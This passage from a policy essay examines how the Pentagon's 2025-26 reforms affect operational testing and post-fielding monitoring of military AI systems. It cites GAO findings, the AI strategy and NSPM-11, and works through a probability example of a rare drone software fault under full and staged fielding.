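The gap is widest in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's route for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding. Military Times reported that in February 2026 DOT&E's list included only 15 of about 110 active efforts on this route, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of them. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

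The cuts also interrupted access to past test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, the contractor that supports DOT&E, manages the office's data store. When work on the support contract stopped, the office had trouble getting at the data for about two months. The institute also decided to reduce its workforce, according to CBS News. A continuum of testing needs evidence that evaluators can keep adding to for decades, so this was a serious weakness. GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data store. It also asked whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programs.

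Congress had asked for an account of how the reorganization affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act. DOT&E had not submitted it by May 2026.

### Faster buying

Hegseth announced his overhaul of weapons buying in a November 2025 speech at the National War College. Portfolio acquisition executives would replace the program executive officers who had supervised program managers. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said.

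Acquisition risk is the danger that a program wastes money, runs late or produces something that does not work. Operational risk is the danger to troops who go into combat without what they need. Accepting more acquisition risk to reduce operational risk makes sense if engineers discover a prototype's failure before anyone depends on it. If the failure first appears in combat, the decision has increased both risks.

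### Testing as a "blocker"

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on January 9, 2026, as a six-page memorandum from Hegseth. It calls for a "wartime approach to blockers" and lists "test and evaluation and certification" alongside contracting, hiring and security approvals. Hegseth may have meant obstacles that hold up testing, such as a shortage of range time, or the tests themselves. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favors the second reading.

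The strategy set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". Almost all the rules for testing AI after fielding are non-statutory, including those on withheld test sets, numerical triggers for new tests and plans to monitor drift. These three come from Pentagon manuals and instructions, so the board could in principle waive any of them. The strategy does not require it to publish its waivers. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering runs the board and oversees both developmental testing and the Chief Digital and AI Office. The same official is therefore responsible for speeding up AI adoption, for part of AI testing, and for hearing requests to skip tests.

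The Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release", and the ability to do this becomes a main criterion for buying a model. DOT&E normally receives the test plan for a program on its oversight list 30 days before the test, so its review could take up the whole deployment window unless the vendor provided the model early.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend. He wanted to give operators AI, gather their feedback "within days not years" and release updates faster than an enemy could adapt. Whether a system keeps its funding will depend largely on measures of its usage and mission impact. Mission impact could include accuracy, but errors may not show up in a usage count, just as they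 may not in a satisfaction survey.

The strategy also created seven "pace-setting" projects, including one for drone swarms and one for AI agents that help plan campaigns. Each was supposed to give a first demonstration within six months. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed that deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status by August 2026. There is therefore little public evidence on whether this style of development works.

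### The June 2026 memorandum and the defense bill

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It repeats the demand for speed, directing agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". But it makes assurance one of its four pillars and requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and evaluation. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". Such monitoring and correction are much of the purpose of testing a system throughout its life.

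The memorandum gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Two White House officials review the methods, which may remain classified. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

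Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs money to that work. The objection is mostly right. The memorandum assigns the job of writing test methods, but it does not specify who must apply them to each new model or what should happen to a model that fails.

Congress could make some of this testing compulsory. Proposals on autonomous weapons in the annual defense bill would write some of the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 into law, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive those rules. The House passed its version of the bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate voted against taking up its own, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending and ethics. Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill in early December.

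### A responsible AI office with three staff

The Pentagon has a separate program, Responsible AI, for making its AI safe and trustworthy. Officials told GAO that the program's central division is responsible for building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring" and for removing policy barriers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, found that the program lacked staff and coordination. The division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest while the Pentagon was restructuring it. The council that coordinates the program did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and it still has no charter.

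GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know. Four reported that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

The survey shows that some teams were building military AI without knowing whether anyone would monitor it in use, and a continuum depends on that monitoring. But its ten projects, some of them at an early stage, cannot represent the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. The survey also ended in August 2025, so it cannot show what the January 2026 strategy changed.

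The principles come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the memo is "not a department instruction" (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by October 22.

### The case against testing in the field

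When Hegseth cut DOT&E, Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the move "reckless and damaging" and warned that leaving the office with minimal staff would expose troops and taxpayers to untested systems. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the Pentagon's AI policy as an "adopt now, build the necessary systems later" approach. They think many of the barriers should have been removed long ago, and that a single test before fielding is obsolete for models that keep changing. But they object that the Pentagon has removed the old checks without building the capacity for new ones.

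These criticisms and the record of earlier systems amount to a serious objection to continuous testing as the Pentagon might practice it. A program manager who wants to skip a difficult test no longer has to argue that it is unnecessary, and can instead promise that testing will continue after fielding. The promise requires nothing of the manager at the time, and it makes skipping the test look responsible.

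Testers lose most of their leverage once a system is in service, because units depend on it and would suffer immediately if it were withdrawn. After the F-35 entered service, even a direct order from DOT&E for more stealth measurements was ignored.

The people harmed when a system fails never agreed to take part in a test. A soldier generally can't refuse to use the equipment the Army issues, and a family living near a suspected missile launcher doesn't know that a new model labeled the launcher. Patients in a drug trial must at least consent, and doctors watch them for side effects.

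Troops are also poorly placed to do the testers' job. They often lack the ground truth, and they have more urgent work than filling in reports. F-35 squadrons found manufacturing defects, but most in-flight resets still go unrecorded. A fault can therefore harm people repeatedly without anyone learning from it.

Kane and Chaudhry add that hurried evaluation can defeat its own purpose. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and stop using it, as the analysts did in Maven's first field trial.

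### The case for early fielding

Hegseth's main answer is that delay is dangerous too. He said that barriers in areas such as data sharing and testing are "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Soldiers waiting for a drone to finish its tests keep scouting on foot, or with an older drone that the enemy has learned to jam. A long test can also go out of date before it ends, because the enemy changes its decoys.

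Some faults are so rare, or depend so much on wartime conditions, that a test range is unlikely to reveal them. Patriot's clock error was one, and its late repair shows the harm delay can do. The case is a better argument for delivering repairs quickly than for skipping tests, though an organization that can't release anything quickly will also be slow to release repairs.

The military can also field a system early but in stages. The Army could send the drone to one unit, watch what happens, and expand its use only if the results are good. Software companies often release updates this way.

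### A fault that appears once in 500 missions

Suppose the reconnaissance drone's software has a fault that appears at random in one mission in 500 and sends the artillery the wrong coordinates. The chance of meeting it at least once in n missions is

1 − (1 − 1/500)^n

This reaches 95 percent after about 1,500 missions. A test range flying four missions a day would need more than a year to fly that many, while a force flying 100 a day would need 15 days.

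Supporters of early fielding can point out that an operational test of 60 missions has only an 11 percent chance of revealing the fault. Even a test of 300 missions would miss it more often than not. A longer test would keep the drone from troops for a year and might still miss other faults that are just as rare.

Critics can use the same figures. In 1,500 missions the fault appears three times on average, so the force completes the test by sending the artillery about three wrong sets of coordinates. The 15-day figure also holds only if operators recognize the fault every time it appears. If they recognize it only one time in five, the force needs about 7,500 missions, or 75 days, for a 95 percent chance of catching it, and the fault would appear about 15 times in that period.

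Testers can also find a fault much faster than by flying random missions, but only if they suspect what triggers it. Suppose the video link drops and reconnects in one mission in 50, and the fault appears in a tenth of those missions, which still makes one mission in 500. Testers who suspect the link and deliberately break it on every mission have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault within 29 missions, or about a week on the range.

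Staged release helps less than it seems to in finding the fault, and more once the fault is found. The table compares fielding the drone everywhere with giving it to one unit that flies five missions a day. It assumes that operators recognize the fault the first time it appears and that the repair takes 15 days, as it did for Patriot's clock in 1991.

| | Whole force | One unit |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until the fault first appears | 5 days | 100 days |
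| Times it appears before anyone knows about it | 1 | 1 |
| Further appearances during the repair, if flights continue | 3 | 0.15 |

With or without staging, someone has to suffer the fault once. Staging mainly prevents repeats while engineers work on a fix, and a commander could also prevent them by grounding every drone on the fifth day. But staging leaves the rest of the force without the drone for an average of 100 days before the fault appears.

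Whether that harm is acceptable depends on how much good the drone does. Suppose it saves one soldier's life in every 250 missions by replacing foot patrols, and each appearance of the fault kills one person. Over 1,500 missions, the drone saves six people and kills three. If it saves only one life in every 1,000 missions, it saves one or two people and still kills three. Anyone making the argument from delay therefore needs an estimate of the drone's benefit, and a test is the most reliable way to get one. The people saved are also soldiers, while those killed may be villagers living at the wrong coordinates.

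Frequent updates make the fault harder to find. If a new model replaces the old one every 30 days, the mission count restarts each time, at least for faults that retraining could introduce. The whole force would fly 3,000 missions with each version, which is plenty, but one unit would fly only 150 and have a 26 percent chance of encountering the fault. A 30-day cycle is therefore hard to combine with a cautious staged release, unless the Army skips some versions.

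### Continued testing or deferred testing?

The example suggests that designed tests should find the common faults before fielding, and monitored use should find the rare ones. Monitored use counts as continued testing only if there is a minimum amount of testing before fielding, early use is limited, users know what is untested, there is independent review, and someone has the power to withdraw the system. The 2025 and 2026 reforms partly meet some of these conditions, but for AI systems outside the strictest legal rules, they look closer to deferred testing than to continued testing.

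The minimum amount of testing does not have to be large. Sixty missions would have a 95 percent chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 20 missions. Hegseth did not change the law that requires an initial operational test for major programs. The September 2026 software instruction also requires AI to meet performance benchmarks before deployment. But each program sets its own benchmarks, and the Barrier Removal Board could waive the instruction because it is not a statute. For the newest commercial models, the AI strategy sets a deadline but no minimum amount of testing.

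Limits on early use would reduce the harm from the faults that remain. For the drone's first 1,500 missions, for example, an observer could confirm every target before the artillery fired. But the strategy mostly calls for broad use. It aims to give leading AI models to three million military and civilian personnel and to keep updating models at every level of command. It also directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to set criteria for "robust experimentation", which could include such limits.

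Troops also need to know what testers have not yet checked. The White House memorandum orders a training curriculum that covers the capabilities and limitations of AI. This should help, but a unit will not learn from a general course that its current model has never flown over snow. Somebody has to record that gap and report it to the unit, in more precise terms than the 1991 warning to Patriot crews.

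The reforms have weakened independent review, although by June 2026 DOT&E was analyzing its workload in response to questions from Congress. An independent reviewer matters more under a continuum than under the old sequence, because someone has to judge whether a program has continued testing as promised.

The reforms do little to strengthen the power to withdraw a system. The June memorandum's limits on contractors keep troops from losing a tool in the middle of a war, but don't make it easier for them to get rid of a bad one. Commanders can still stop using a system, and the strategy allows the Pentagon to drop systems that score poorly on usage and mission impact. The drone in the example might score well on both, since it would work in 499 missions out of 500. None of the reforms names an official who must ground it after the first mission with wrong coordinates.
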